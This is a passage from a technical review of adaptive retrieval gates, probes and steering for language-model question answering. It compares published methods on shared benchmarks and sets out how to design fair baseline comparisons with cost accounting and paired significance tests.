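The developer chooses the threshold t on held-out questions, and lowering it produces more searches. The rule is called a gate.

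Never retrieving and always retrieving are baselines that need no signal. The invented model from earlier answers 60 of 100 questions correctly closed-book and 78 with retrieval, which corrects 22 wrong answers and makes 4 right answers wrong. Suppose a gate retrieves for 50 of the questions, including 18 of the 22 that retrieval corrects and 1 of the 4 that it makes wrong. The model then gets 60 + 18 − 1 = 77 right, almost as many as with constant retrieval, using half the searches.

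A random gate that also searches for 50 questions would get 69 right on average, so choosing the questions well adds 8 correct answers. Testing a simple uncertainty score in the same loop shows whether that gain requires an internal signal. An ideal gate, which searches exactly when searching helps, would get 82 right.

Dong, Qin and Shah (2026), in *Know Before You Fetch*, give a formula for the gain over a random gate:

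accuracy(gate) − accuracy(random) = Cov(r, d).

The variable r is 1 if the gate searches and 0 if it doesn't. The variable d is +1 if retrieval corrects a wrong answer, −1 if it makes a correct answer wrong, and 0 if it changes neither. In the example, the value is 0.17 − 0.50 × 0.18 = 0.08. A good gate therefore has to predict d, which is harder than predicting whether the closed-book answer is wrong. The hypothetical model gets 40 questions wrong closed-book, and searching doesn't help with 18 of them.

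Dong and colleagues also prove how much accuracy an ideal gate adds over the better of always retrieving and never retrieving. The gain equals the share of answers that retrieval corrects or the share it spoils, whichever is smaller. In the example, it is 4 points. When retrieval rarely spoils an answer, no gate can add much accuracy, so the case for using one depends on how many searches it saves.

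### Thirty-five methods on the same questions

*Adaptive Retrieval without Self-Knowledge?* (Moskvoretskii, Lysyuk and colleagues, 2025) compared 35 methods using Llama 3.1 8B and BM25, a search method that matches words. The comparison used 500 questions from each of six datasets. Most questions in Natural Questions, SQuAD and TriviaQA need one fact, while those in 2WikiMultiHopQA, HotpotQA and Musique need several.

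Eight of the methods are published pipelines:

- SeaKR searches when the model's internal states suggest uncertainty, then reorders the passages by how much each one reduces it.
- DRAGIN watches token probabilities and attention while the model writes, and builds its search query from the attention weights.
- FLARE searches when the model writes a token with low probability, then regenerates the text.
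- Rowen, which has three versions, searches when answers disagree across languages or across models.
- AdaptiveRAG uses a small text classifier that reads the question and chooses no search, one search or several.
- IRCoT searches for every question and alternates further searches with steps of reasoning.

The other 27 methods are uncertainty scores placed in the simple loop above. Most use token probabilities or agreement between samples, and three use activations. The table gives the share of answers that contain the reference answer, and the last column gives model calls per question on Natural Questions. The ideal gate's scores come from *LLM-Independent Adaptive RAG* (Marina, Ivanov and colleagues, 2025), which used the same model, search method and datasets.

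| Method | Natural Questions | SQuAD | TriviaQA | 2Wiki | HotpotQA | Musique | Calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never retrieve | 0.446 | 0.176 | 0.636 | 0.318 | 0.286 | 0.106 | 1.0 |
| Always retrieve | 0.496 | 0.312 | 0.610 | 0.374 | 0.410 | 0.100 | 1.0 |
| SeaKR | 0.406 | 0.268 | 0.656 | 0.398 | 0.424 | 0.118 | 14.6 |
| DRAGIN | 0.480 | 0.298 | 0.666 | 0.456 | 0.430 | 0.134 | 4.5 |
| FLARE | 0.450 | 0.238 | 0.648 | 0.424 | 0.372 | 0.090 | 3.1 |
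| Rowen, comparing models | 0.494 | 0.196 | 0.656 | 0.444 | 0.356 | 0.104 | 29.5 |
| AdaptiveRAG | 0.496 | 0.286 | 0.628 | 0.454 | 0.414 | 0.140 | 2.0 |
| IRCoT | 0.478 | 0.268 | 0.608 | 0.454 | 0.438 | 0.138 | 2.7 |
| Best simple score | 0.512 | 0.318 | 0.662 | 0.384 | 0.414 | 0.104 | 1.8 |
| Ideal gate | 0.608 | 0.360 | 0.736 | 0.500 | 0.460 | 0.164 | 1.6 |

On Natural Questions, SeaKR did worse than never retrieving, and no pipeline beat always retrieving, though the best simple score beat it by 0.016. On TriviaQA, retrieval lowered accuracy on average, so choosing when to retrieve could help more. DRAGIN reached 0.666 there, and the best simple score reached 0.662.

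A random gate's expected result can be calculated from the first two rows. On Natural Questions, two simple scores tied at 0.512. One of them, which measures how similar the sampled answers are in wording, triggered retrieval for 58% of the questions. A random gate with the same retrieval rate would reach about 0.475. On TriviaQA, the best simple score triggered retrieval for 28% of the questions, and a random gate with that rate would reach about 0.629. The simple scores therefore beat random selection by 3 to 4 points, but they were still far from ideal. On Natural Questions, an ideal gate would beat always retrieving by 0.112, and the best simple score beat it by a seventh of that.

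The call counts somewhat understate the computation that the simple scores need. The 1.8 calls include one trial answer and a second answer for the 81% of questions with a search, but not the extra samples that both of the tied scores need. The highest entropy of any token in the trial answer, a score that needs no extra samples, reached 0.506 with 1.7 calls. Even with the sampling included, computing all 27 scores took less than an hour in total, compared with about 6 hours for SeaKR.

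### Why SeaKR's good signal did not help

Moskvoretskii and colleagues measured how well each method separated questions the model could answer closed-book from those it couldn't. SeaKR's signal was among the best, with an AUROC of 0.64 on Natural Questions, 0.77 on SQuAD and 0.78 on TriviaQA. On each dataset, this was at least as high as the AUROC of any of the five simple scores they examined closely.

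But the signal never affected the decision. SeaKR treated every question as unknown, averaging 1.00 searches per question on all three datasets, even though the model could answer 45%, 18% and 64% of the questions closed-book. Every score fell on the same side of the threshold, so the signal made no difference however well it ranked the questions. Moskvoretskii and colleagues kept the threshold from the original SeaKR paper, and they report that the others they tried did no better.

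SeaKR therefore in effect always retrieved, and its score differed from the baseline's because it ranked passages and wrote answers differently. These differences lowered accuracy by 0.090 on Natural Questions and raised it by 0.046 on TriviaQA. Part of the loss is probably due to the scoring rule, which counts an answer as correct if it contains the reference and so favours longer answers. When Moskvoretskii and colleagues required an exact match, SeaKR trailed always retrieving on Natural Questions by only 0.028. The lenient rule had the opposite effect on Rowen, which scored 0.494 under it and 0.002 under exact match.

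DRAGIN also treated every TriviaQA question as unknown and made about two searches per question, so its success there did not come from skipping searches. Its signal had an AUROC of 0.52 on that dataset, close to chance. The gain more likely came from better queries or from searching partway through an answer. Across all the methods and datasets, the correlation between AUROC and answer accuracy was −0.02, so neither can be used as a proxy for the other.

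### Questions that take several steps

On 2WikiMultiHopQA the order reversed. The best simple score reached 0.384, while four pipelines reached between 0.444 and 0.456. The simple loop can add only one search, on the user's original question, and that search often misses the later facts. A score for the whole answer also doesn't show which fact is missing.

SeaKR's signal was weaker here too, with an AUROC of 0.55 on HotpotQA, 0.56 on Musique and 0.37 on 2WikiMultiHopQA, where the model appeared more certain about questions it got wrong. Moskvoretskii and colleagues suggest that internal states carry less information about complex questions. AdaptiveRAG's classifier, which uses only the question, reached 0.71 on 2WikiMultiHopQA, although its training data came from the same six datasets.

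Most of the pipelines' advantage seems to come from searching repeatedly rather than from deciding when to search. IRCoT searches for every question, yet it scored 0.454 on 2WikiMultiHopQA and scored highest of the tested methods on HotpotQA. DRAGIN was about as accurate as IRCoT on all three multi-step datasets, with fewer searches (2.9 per question instead of 4.4 on 2WikiMultiHopQA). The right baseline for a gate on multi-step questions is therefore a system that always searches several times.

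Newer designs apply the retrieval gate at each reasoning step. *When to Retrieve During Reasoning* (2026) combines the model's stated confidence in its current conclusion, the consistency of its reasoning, and how evenly the search scores for each named entity are spread over candidate documents. None of these signals requires the model's activations, so a step-level probe would also have text-only alternatives.

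### How the best simple score was chosen

The "best simple score" is a different score on different datasets, because Moskvoretskii and colleagues picked the best of 27 on each one. For each score, they also reported the best of five classifiers that turn it into a decision. With 135 combinations to choose from, some will look good by luck, and a developer would have to choose one before seeing the test results.

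The margins are small enough for this to matter. The lead of 0.016 on Natural Questions is 8 questions out of 500, and each result has a standard deviation of about 0.02, although a paired comparison on the same questions would be more precise. Choosing the best score for each dataset gives an average of 0.399 over the six datasets, compared with 0.394 for using the wording-similarity score throughout, 0.384 for always retrieving and 0.378 for SeaKR. More than half of the wording-similarity score's lead over always retrieving comes from TriviaQA, where never retrieving would have worked nearly as well.

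The three activation-based scores in the simple loop hardly worked as gates. They triggered retrieval for every question on Natural Questions and for at most 8% of questions on TriviaQA, so they performed about as well as the better fixed policy on each dataset. Scores trained on one dataset also triggered retrieval more often when used on another, though the loss in accuracy was usually below 4%.

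### Gates that see only the question

A gate that uses only the question is equivalent to a text-only control. Marina and colleagues built such gates from 27 features, including how many people view an entity's Wikipedia page, how often its name occurs in a large text collection, and whether the question asks for a comparison or a count. One group depends on the model more than the others do, because it uses the model's stated confidence about each entity, stored in advance.

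Marina and colleagues conclude that these gates match the more complex methods with much less computation. On Natural Questions, however, the popularity gate searched for 92% of the questions and scored 0.498, only one question better than always retrieving. On TriviaQA it searched for 15% and scored 0.632, exactly the expected score of a random gate. A gate based on question type did better there, scoring 0.640 compared with about 0.628 for a random gate. Gates that use question features mostly match the uncertainty scores because both are close to a fixed policy.

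A combination of features scored 0.122 on Musique, compared with 0.100 for always retrieving. This apparent success is doubtful because the paper lists the combination's search rate as 100%, so the two scores should have matched.

In *Predicting the Benefit of Retrieval Augmentation in Open-Domain Question Answering*, Dado, Carmel and Kurland (2026) trained and tested predictors of how much retrieval improves an answer, rather than whether the model already knows it. Statistics about the question's words, such as how rare they are, were "entirely ineffective". A probe that reads the model's internal state before it answers did much better. The best predictor was a text model that reads the question, the passages and the generated answer. It needs no activations, but it can run only after an answer has been generated, so the probe is faster. Using the predictors to decide when to include passages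 gave better answers than always including them.

### Newer models and better search

Dong and colleagues tested a gate based on the average log-probability of a closed-book answer, using Qwen3 models with 8 and 32 billion parameters. They searched by meaning instead of by matching words, over either a small pool of passages for each question, which usually contained the answer, or 3.5 million Wikipedia passages. The baseline either retrieved the same number of passages for every question or chose randomly between two numbers, whichever worked best under the same cap on average passages per question. The table shows six of the seven settings with a cap of two. Its last column compares policies that take equal time, including the time for the closed-book answer.

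| Dataset, source and model | Never | Five passages | Corrected | Spoiled | Gate's gain, same cap | Gate's gain, equal time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA, pool, 8B | 0.541 | 0.841 | 0.337 | 0.037 | +0.011 | −0.030 |
| Natural Questions, pool, 8B | 0.237 | 0.659 | 0.443 | 0.021 | +0.002 | −0.033 |
| TriviaQA, Wikipedia, 8B | 0.541 | 0.555 | 0.147 | 0.132 | +0.051 | +0.044 |
| Natural Questions, Wikipedia, 8B | 0.237 | 0.323 | 0.169 | 0.084 | +0.006 | −0.027 |
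| TriviaQA, Wikipedia, 32B | 0.682 | 0.616 | 0.092 | 0.158 | +0.010 | +0.010 |
| Natural Questions, Wikipedia, 32B | 0.348 | 0.346 | 0.123 | 0.125 | +0.035 | +0.032 |

With good passages, retrieval made few correct answers wrong and the gate gained almost nothing, as expected from the result about the ideal gate. The gate gained most where passages corrected about as many answers as they made wrong. The 32B model's gain of 0.035 fell to 0.006 when answers were scored by exact match, because the model wrote longer answers when it had passages. When retrieval was capped at half a passage per question, the gate beat the baseline in all seven settings, by 0.010 to 0.075. Confidence also predicted whether one passage would help (AUROC 0.63 to 0.74), but it mostly did not predict whether five would be better than one.

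Sah, Zhang and Lian (2026), in *Beyond Self-Knowledge*, tested much newer models on 500 questions from each of the same six datasets. Their access service identified the models as GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 5. Each model gave a trial answer and stated its confidence, and the system searched if the confidence was too low. They scored answers by F1, which measures word overlap with the reference answer.

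| Policy | Average F1 |
|---|---|
| Never retrieve | 0.401 |
| Random gate, same search rate | 0.459 |
| Always retrieve | 0.467 |
| Stated-confidence gate | 0.483 |
| Ideal gate | 0.523 |

The gate fetched 20% fewer passages than always retrieving but used 28% more tokens, because it required a trial answer to every question. After correction for multiple tests, it beat always retrieving in only two of the 18 combinations of model and dataset, and lost in one.

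One of those two wins, GPT-5.5's gain of 0.034 on Natural Questions, is too large to come from the gate. The gate skipped the search for only 6 of the 500 questions, so it could have added at most 0.012, even by turning six worthless answers into perfect ones. On 2WikiMultiHopQA, the gate searched for every GPT-5.5 question and still scored 0.015 above always retrieving. Differences between runs are evidently as large as the average gain of 0.016. The search used simple word matching over at most 18,000 documents, so these results are weak evidence about how the gate would perform with a strong search engine.

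Neither study tested SeaKR or DRAGIN, so neither shows whether simple scores would still beat them on newer models. Choosing questions for retrieval by simple confidence still worked better than choosing them at random. Its advantage over always retrieving depended on how often retrieval makes an answer worse, and shrank or disappeared once the computation for the trial answer was counted.

### Probes as gates

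That delay is the best argument for a probe. In the experiments by Dong and colleagues, the 8-billion-parameter model took 107 milliseconds to write a closed-book answer on TriviaQA, compared with 132 to search Wikipedia and answer with one passage. A gate that needs the closed-book answer would have to skip 81% of the searches there to be as fast as always searching. A probe that reads the question before the model writes anything, as the semantic entropy probes described earlier can, avoids nearly all of this delay. The gate in *Retrieval as a Decision* (2025) is a low-compute alternative that needs no training and uses the entropy or variation of only the opening tokens of a trial answer.

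The most accurate probes are somewhat slower. In *Locating Answer-Correctness Signals in Frozen Large Language Models*, Liu, Tang and Tung (2026) built BEATRICE, a detector for Qwen3.5-9B that combines hidden states, token probabilities, attention and the size of each layer's updates. They found that the usable signal is concentrated in the answer's tokens, so the model has to write an answer before the detector can assess it. The table compares AUROC for closed-book answers, the setting in which a retrieval gate operates.

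| Detector | Datasets used in training | PopQA | Natural Questions | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BEATRICE | 0.839 | 0.924 | 0.814 | 0.874 |
| Best sampling score | 0.805 | 0.884 | 0.802 | 0.921 |

BEATRICE's leads on PopQA and Natural Questions, which it had not seen in training, were not statistically significant. Text-only classifiers trained on the same data came within a few points on familiar datasets but did much worse on the hardest new ones, which is some evidence that the activations add information. *Can Linear Probes Measure LLM Uncertainty?* (2025) reports a clearer lead over semantic entropy on TriviaQA (0.877 to 0.829 for Llama 3.1 8B), but its probe also reads the activations after the model has written an answer.

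Liu and colleagues use estimates from BEATRICE at two points in their retrieval loop: before a search, to decide whether to run it, and afterward, to decide whether to keep the new answer or search again. The second estimate could help identify answers that a bad passage has made worse, which is impossible with a gate used only before the search.

SeaKR shows why detection scores like these do not establish that a probe makes a better gate. The probe has to be tested in the retrieval loop against a simple score, with both using the same number of searches. *Interpretable Uncertainty for Adaptive Retrieval and Reasoning in Question Answering* (Dey, Ounis and McDonald, 2026) proposes probes that would distinguish missing knowledge, which calls for a search, from conflicting knowledge, which may only call for more reasoning. Its preliminary results use entropy scores instead of these probes.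 On Natural Questions, Llama-2-7B with semantic entropy as the gate scored 5.9 points higher than it did when never retrieving and 3.3 points higher than when always retrieving.

Many current systems let the model decide when to retrieve. *Deep Research* (2025), a survey of search agents, describes Search-R1, which uses reinforcement learning to teach a model when to search and what to search for. For a model trained this way, a probe-based gate also has to beat the model's own decisions about when to search.

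## Designing a fair comparison

A comparison can fail if the researchers don't decide beforehand which rival explanation they need to rule out. Following the steps below in order helps avoid this. An arm is one version of the system being tested, such as the model with retrieval but no steering.

1. State the claim in a sentence, including the setting it covers.
2. Choose the baseline most likely to defeat it.
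3. Fix the model, the questions, the grading and any retrieved passages.
4. Tune every arm with equal effort, on questions kept apart from the test.
5. Test every arm on new questions, some of them from a different dataset.
6. Count what each arm costs to prepare and to run.
7. Compare the arms question by question, and report the uncertainty of the difference.

The claim comes first because researchers who settle it after seeing the results can choose whichever baseline their method happened to beat.

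### Matching the baseline to the claim

A baseline tests a claim if the claim would fail should the baseline do equally well. The unmodified model seldom meets this standard.

| Claim | Baseline that could defeat it | What to compare |
|---|---|---|
| The probe reads an internal signal that the text lacks | Text-only classifier trained on the same labels | AUROC on new data, separately and combined |
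| This particular direction causes the change | Random vectors of the same size | Answers corrected and answers spoiled |
| Steering brings out knowledge the model fails to use | A better prompt, or reasoning before answering | Correct closed-book answers |
| The probe catches errors that repeated sampling misses | Semantic entropy over ten samples | AUROC where all samples agree |
| The method makes good use of extra computation | Repeated sampling | Accuracy at equal cost |
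| The probe is a better retrieval gate | A simple confidence score | Accuracy with equally many searches |
| The detector checks answers better than reading the evidence does | A judge trained on the same labels | AUROC against independent labels |
| The method improves a retrieval system | The same system and passages without the method | Correct, false and unfaithful answers |
| The method reduces users' errors | The best retrieval those users could have | Correct, wrong and declined questions |

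A paper that claims a probe reads the model's knowledge needs a text-only control. If it also claims that the probe will make a medical assistant safer, it needs to compare the probe with retrieval as well.

Prompting belongs in nearly every steering study because it takes little work. *Towards Steering without Sacrifice* (2026) includes it as a baseline throughout for that reason. For detectors, Dubanowska and colleagues recommend two baselines, a simple linear probe and a naive rule built from features of the training set. They also suggest checking that a detector follows logic and doesn't rate both a statement and its negation as true. They cite earlier work in which negating the test sentences reduced the accuracy of SAPLMA, the probe on hidden states, to chance.

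### Fixing the model, the questions and the passages

Every arm should use the same model weights, prompt, answer-length limit and grader, except where the method itself changes one of them. Copying a competing method's score from its paper breaks this rule. A difference in set-up can change scores by more than the gap between two methods, as the scores for inference-time intervention and DoLa showed.

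Ganesh and colleagues found that rewording a question can change which documents a search returns, so the safest procedure is to search once, save the passages and give every retrieval arm the same text. For methods that generate their own search queries, fixing the passages would remove part of the method. Huang recommends testing those methods on the same document collection and scoring the search and the answer separately. Without separate scores, a reader can't tell whether a method found better evidence or made better use of the same evidence.

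In one comparison in Huang's review, two systems, EFEC and RARR, revised the same drafts using the same retrieved passages, so the difference in their results must come from the editing. On drafts answering Natural Questions, EFEC raised the score for source support by 12.9 points and RARR raised it by 8.0. But EFEC preserved the draft's original intent in only 16% of cases, compared with 90% for RARR. A table with only the support score would have ranked EFEC first, even though RARR is the better system for most purposes.

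The grader should not know which arm produced an answer, and should not base its labels on evidence available to only one arm. Such labels can favour that arm, just as search-assisted labels can favour a search-based checker.

### Equal tuning and new questions

Steering usually has more settings to tune than the methods it is compared with. A team may try 60 combinations of layer and strength, then write only three prompts for the baseline. Suppose that none of these choices affects accuracy, but that each score on the tuning questions varies independently by chance, with a standard deviation of 1 point. The best of the 60 steering settings will score about 2.3 points above average and the best of the three prompts about 0.8, so the larger search alone gives steering a lead of 1.5 points.

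A method tuned over more settings can score higher by chance on the questions used for tuning. Testing on new questions removes that advantage, but a longer search may also find a setting that works better, so each method should get a similar number of trials.

*When Is Rank-1 Steering Cheap?* (2026) illustrates the difficulty of a fair comparison, though it steers toward general concepts instead of true answers. The same judge scored prompting and steering, which is good practice. After a search over settings, steering matched or beat prompting on some concepts and trailed it on others. However, the usual prompting score was an average over prompts, while the steering score came from the best intervention found in the search. This mismatch does little harm in the paper because it treats prompting as a reference line, not a competing method. A paper claiming that steering beats prompting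 would have to search over prompts too.

The questions therefore fall into three sets: one for training probes or computing directions, one for choosing settings, and one for the final test. Dubanowska and colleagues go further and recommend tuning on one dataset and testing on another, even for methods with no trained classifier. Their results for ReDeEP, the detector based on attention and stored knowledge, show why one such test isn't enough. With settings tuned on Dolly, its AUROC on RAGTruth fell only from 0.754 to 0.723, but when it was tuned on RAGTruth and tested on Dolly, its performance fell to chance.

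### Coverage and two kinds of error

Some arms decline questions, so accuracy on the answered questions isn't enough. Three quantities describe the outcome:

coverage = answered / submitted

error among answered questions = wrong / answered

error per submitted question = wrong / submitted

The last is the product of the other two. Consider two systems that each receive 1,000 questions.

| | System A | System B |
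|---|---|---|
| Answered | 1,000 | 700 |
| Wrong | 240 | 140 |
| Correct | 760 | 560 |
| Coverage | 100% | 70% |
| Error among answered questions | 24% | 20% |
| Error per submitted question | 24% | 14% |

System B has the lower error on both measures, but it gives 200 fewer correct answers. If B is simply A with a rule for declining, the rule prevented 100 wrong answers but also lost 200 correct ones. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. If a correct answer is worth 1, a declined question 0 and a wrong answer −k, then A is worth 760 − 240k and B is worth 560 − 140k. These are equal at k = 2, so B is better only if a wrong answer does more than twice as much harm as a correct answer does good, which is plausible for questions about drug doses but doubtful for trivia questions.

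To judge B's method, researchers should make A decline 300 questions too. If A declined at random, it would make about 168 errors on the remaining 700, so B's rule avoids 28 more errors than chance would. Declining by a simple confidence score might avoid just as many. *AUC-based Selective Classification* (2022) describes the general form of this approach, which is to set a minimum coverage and find the system with the lowest error among the questions it answers. Plotting error against coverage shows the comparison at every threshold, so researchers can't report only the one that suits their method.

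Averaging over the whole plot gives a single number, but the choice of error measure affects it. At very low coverage, one confident mistake among ten answers is a 10% error rate, so a few such mistakes can dominate an average of error among answered questions. *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* (2024) recommends averaging error per submitted question instead. With accuracy a when the system answers everything, and AUROC for how well confidence separates right from wrong answers, the average is

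(1 − AUROC) × a(1 − a) + ½(1 − a)².

Suppose a retrieval system has an accuracy of 0.76 and an AUROC of 0.80, and steering raises the accuracy to 0.77 but lowers the AUROC to 0.75. The average error rises from 0.065 to 0.071. The steered system gives more correct answers when it answers every question, but its confidence is a worse guide to which answers to withhold.

### Counting costs

A fair account separates the costs a developer pays once from those that recur with every question.

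| Resource | What to report | Easily missed |
|---|---|---|
| Labels | Number of marked answers each arm uses | Answers marked only to set a threshold |
| Tuning | Settings tried and questions per setting | Settings the team tried and abandoned |
| Model calls | Calls per question | Trial answers, judges and rewritten text |
| Tokens | Tokens read and tokens written | Long passages, and drafts the user never sees |
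| Searches | Searches per question | Repeated searches within one answer |
| Latency | Waiting time on named hardware | Steps that must wait for one another |
| Access | Text, token probabilities or weights | A second, open model that reads the answers |

Steering shows why one-off computation matters. Trying 10 layers and 6 strengths on 500 questions requires generating 30,000 answers, but adding the vector afterwards takes almost no extra computation. Sampling ten answers per question needs no such search but generates nine extra answers every time, so it uses more computation in total after about 3,300 questions. A hospital with a few hundred queries a month and a search engine with millions a day could reasonably choose different methods.

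The unit of cost can also change which comparison is equal. Wang, Jain and colleagues (2024), in *Reasoning in Token Economies*, consider model calls, total tokens and money, with the price of a question given by

price = α₁ × tokens read + α₂ × tokens written.

If a prompt has 50 tokens, an answer has 100, and retrieved passages add 700 to the prompt, the retrieval arm uses 850 tokens. The same number of tokens would allow eight answers without retrieval, provided the samples share one reading of the prompt. But if a written token costs five times as much as a token read, the price of the retrieval arm would pay for only about 2.4 answers without retrieval, before any search fee. It is fairest to report the result at both equal token count and equal price, with searches listed separately.

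### Repeated sampling at the same budget

Researchers studying reasoning methods have already faced the problem of unequal budgets. Many of these methods have a model criticise its answer, debate with copies of itself or explore several lines of thought. They often outperform a single answer, but they make the model write much more.

Wang, Jain and colleagues compared these methods with self-consistency, which takes a vote over independent samples, under a cap of 20 model calls or 10,000 tokens per question. Self-consistency usually matched or beat the more elaborate methods. In a debate among six copies of a model, the first round is the same as drawing six samples. Later rounds helped less than drawing further independent samples, apparently because the copies' answers became more alike. One method, a search over partial solutions, beat sampling by a wide margin with GPT-4 on a number puzzle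 called the Game of 24, but it did worse than sampling with GPT-3.5.

Those results came without confidence intervals, so *Sample More, Reflect Less* (Mirzaei, 2026) repeated the test with three small Qwen models and 150 questions from each of two mathematics benchmarks. Mirzaei generated 16 independent solutions to each question, then voted over random subsets of them to find the accuracy of self-consistency at any number of samples up to 16. Mirzaei then read off self-consistency's accuracy at the measured number of tokens each method used.

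One debate result shows the typical effect of matching token use. On competition problems, the 3-billion-parameter model scored 55.7% with a single random sample and 64.0% with debate, an apparent gain of 8.3 points, but voting with the same number of tokens as debate scored 66.4%. In 36 such comparisons, no method reliably beat voting, and voting reliably beat the other method in ten. Only two of those ten differences remained significant after correction for all 36 tests.

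Another test in the study is a useful template for evaluating probes that choose among sampled answers. In best-of-N, the model generates eight solutions and then picks one. Comparing that pick with the result of a vote over the same eight solutions isolates the effect of the selection method. On competition problems, voting beat the model's own choice by 17.3 points at 3 billion parameters and by a statistically insignificant 1.3 points at 7 billion. A probe that selects answers should also be compared with voting on identical samples, so that only the selection rule differs.

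Mirzaei counted only the tokens a model writes, which favours methods that reread long drafts. Counting the tokens it reads as well widened Best-of-N's deficit on those 3-billion-parameter runs from 14.1 to 16.8 points.

A limit applied equally to every method can still favor some of them. Mirzaei capped every answer at 1,024 tokens, which cut off some long solutions. On the competition problems, methods that write one answer lost 10% or more of their answers, while methods that vote lost well under 1%. When the analysis kept only questions that every method had finished, Best-of-N with the largest model went from 2.4 points behind voting to 2.7 points ahead, a statistically significant lead. That subset leaves out the hardest questions, so neither result is clearly right.

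If a method decides when to act, the comparison should also report how often it acts. Reflexion has the model check its own answer and try again if it judges the answer wrong. The smallest model judged all its answers correct, so it never tried again, and the method scored well partly because it used little compute. Accuracy alone would not have revealed this, or that SeaKR searched too often, which Moskvoretskii and colleagues found by counting its searches.

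More sampling can't strengthen every baseline. *Scaling Evaluation-time Compute with Reasoning Models as Evaluators* (2025) matches the compute of its own method by having competing evaluators vote over several attempts, but notes that this doesn't help scoring models that return the same number every time. It doesn't help a probe on a fixed answer either, for the same reason. Ordinary steering adds very little compute per question, so the equal-compute baseline for it is a well-chosen prompt, with labels and tuning runs counted for both.

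### Retrieval and steering in a two-by-two design

To learn whether steering adds anything to retrieval, researchers need to test the model four ways: with neither method, with steering alone, with retrieval alone, and with both. Here are invented results for 1,000 questions.

| Correct answers | Without steering | With steering | Gain from steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without retrieval | 600 | 650 | +50 |
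| With retrieval | 760 | 770 | +10 |

Steering adds 5 points without documents and 1 point with them. A paper that tested only the condition without documents (the top row) would report the 5-point gain. A paper that compared the plain model with the full system would report a 17-point gain, even though retrieval alone adds 16 points.

The change in the gain is called the interaction:

(770 − 760) − (650 − 600) = −40, or −4 points.

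If the two gains were additive, using both methods together would give 810 correct answers. A negative interaction suggests that the methods overlap, while a positive one would mean that each helps the other, as might happen if steering made the model attend more to its documents.

Counting the individual changes helps explain why steering gains less when retrieval is added. Suppose steering corrects 90 answers and spoils 40 without retrieval, but corrects 40 and spoils 30 with it. Huang suggests dividing the number corrected by the number of answers that were wrong before steering, and the number spoiled by the number that were right.

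| | Wrong answers corrected | Right answers spoiled |
|---|---|---|
| Without retrieval | 90 of 400 (22.5%) | 40 of 600 (6.7%) |
| With retrieval | 40 of 240 (16.7%) | 30 of 760 (3.9%) |

With retrieval, the model makes fewer errors for steering to correct and gives more right answers that steering can spoil. Even if steering had corrected and spoiled answers at the same rates as in the closed-book setting, it would have gained only about 3 answers. So the smaller gain doesn't mean that steering became less effective. Still, steering adds at most 1 point for a user who already has retrieval.

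Adding a third column to the design, with a random vector of the same size, would show how much of each gain depends on the steering direction. A third row with verified passages would show what remains when the search never fails. *Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality* (2026) also crossed components, using a factorial design for the parts of retrieval systems, and found that the most important interactions depended on the metric. For example, checks on the finished answer changed faithfulness but not how well the search ranked documents.

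### Is the last point real?

Both retrieval arms answered the same 1,000 questions. They agreed on 930, with 730 right in both and 200 wrong in both. Only the other 70 can show which arm is better. McNemar's test asks whether they split more unevenly than coin tosses would. With b answers corrected and c spoiled, the statistic is

χ² = (b − c)² / (b + c) = (40 − 30)² / 70 = 1.43,

which gives a p-value of about 0.23. If steering had no effect on average, a split at least this uneven would turn up in about 23% of such experiments. The data therefore don't establish the last point of improvement.

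Papers use slightly different versions of the test. *Evaluating Ukrainian Grammatical Competence in Language Models* (2026) subtracts 1 from the difference before squaring it, to correct for approximating whole-number counts with a smooth curve. That lowers the statistic to 1.16 and raises the p-value to about 0.28. *MameLoshnLM* (2026) avoids the approximation by computing the coin-toss probabilities exactly, which also gives a p-value of about 0.28 here. The exact version is safer when few answers change.

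A p-value of 0.23 doesn't show that steering adds nothing, either. The 95% confidence interval for the gain runs from about −0.6 to +2.6 points, so the true effect could be a small loss or a useful improvement. *RDF-Based Structured Quality Assessment Representation of Multilingual LLM Evaluations* (2025) gives a more extreme example from a comparison of two models on the same questions under several kinds of context. For German questions with incomplete context, the difference was not significant, but the interval extended about 25 points either way, so the result provides almost no evidence about which model is better.

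Pairing narrows the interval in the steering example. An analysis that used only the two totals, 760 and 770, would give a margin of 3.7 points instead of 1.6. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, calls this a "free" reduction in variance because it takes no extra runs. Researchers only need to save the result for each question.

The same data give stronger evidence about the interaction, which is how much retrieval changes steering's gain. The estimate is −4 points, with a margin of error of about 2.8 points if the questions that steering changes with retrieval are unrelated to those it changes without retrieval. Under that assumption, the experiment is good evidence that retrieval shrinks steering's gain, but it doesn't show whether any gain is left.

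### How many questions are enough

Miller also gives a formula for planning the size of a test. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference δ at the 5% level, the number of questions should be about

n = 7.85 × V / δ²,

where V is the variance of the difference between the two arms' scores on one question. When arms differ on 7% of the questions, V is about 0.07. Detecting a gain of 1 point then takes roughly 5,500 questions. With 1,000 questions, the smallest gain the test could reliably detect is about 2.3 points. Miller's own example has a larger variance, 1/9, and needs 969 questions to detect 3 points.

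If the arms answer with some randomness, averaging several answers per question makes smaller differences detectable. In another of Miller's examples, a test with 198 questions can detect a difference of 13.2 points with one answer per question from each model, and 7.5 points with ten. Miller advises against removing the randomness just to reduce noise, because that changes the model's behaviour and can even increase the variance between questions.

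The formula assumes that questions are independent, but answers to questions about the same passage tend to be right or wrong together, as do answers to different phrasings of the same question. Five phrasings of 200 questions therefore provide less information than 1,000 separate questions. On DROP, a reading test with many questions per passage, Miller found that accounting for this correlation tripled the standard error.

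Running many arms also makes false positives more likely. *Cross-Lingual Steering for Figurative Language Generation* (2026) made 408 comparisons in its main analysis, each on about 500 held-out prompts. Even if steering had no effect, about 20 of them would be expected to have p-values below 0.05. The paper used exact McNemar tests and adjusted them for the number of comparisons, and studies of steering against hallucination could do the same. For experiments with more than two arms, *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) fits one model to all the scores, with a separate term for each question's difficulty. A simpler option is to name one main comparison in advance, such as retrieval with and without steering, and treat the others as exploratory.

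### When fewer baselines will do

Researchers may object that running every baseline is too expensive for early work. A student testing a new idea about activations may have one graphics processor and no search system. Requiring every baseline would favour large laboratories, and a rough first version of a method might be abandoned for performing worse than a polished one before anyone could improve it.

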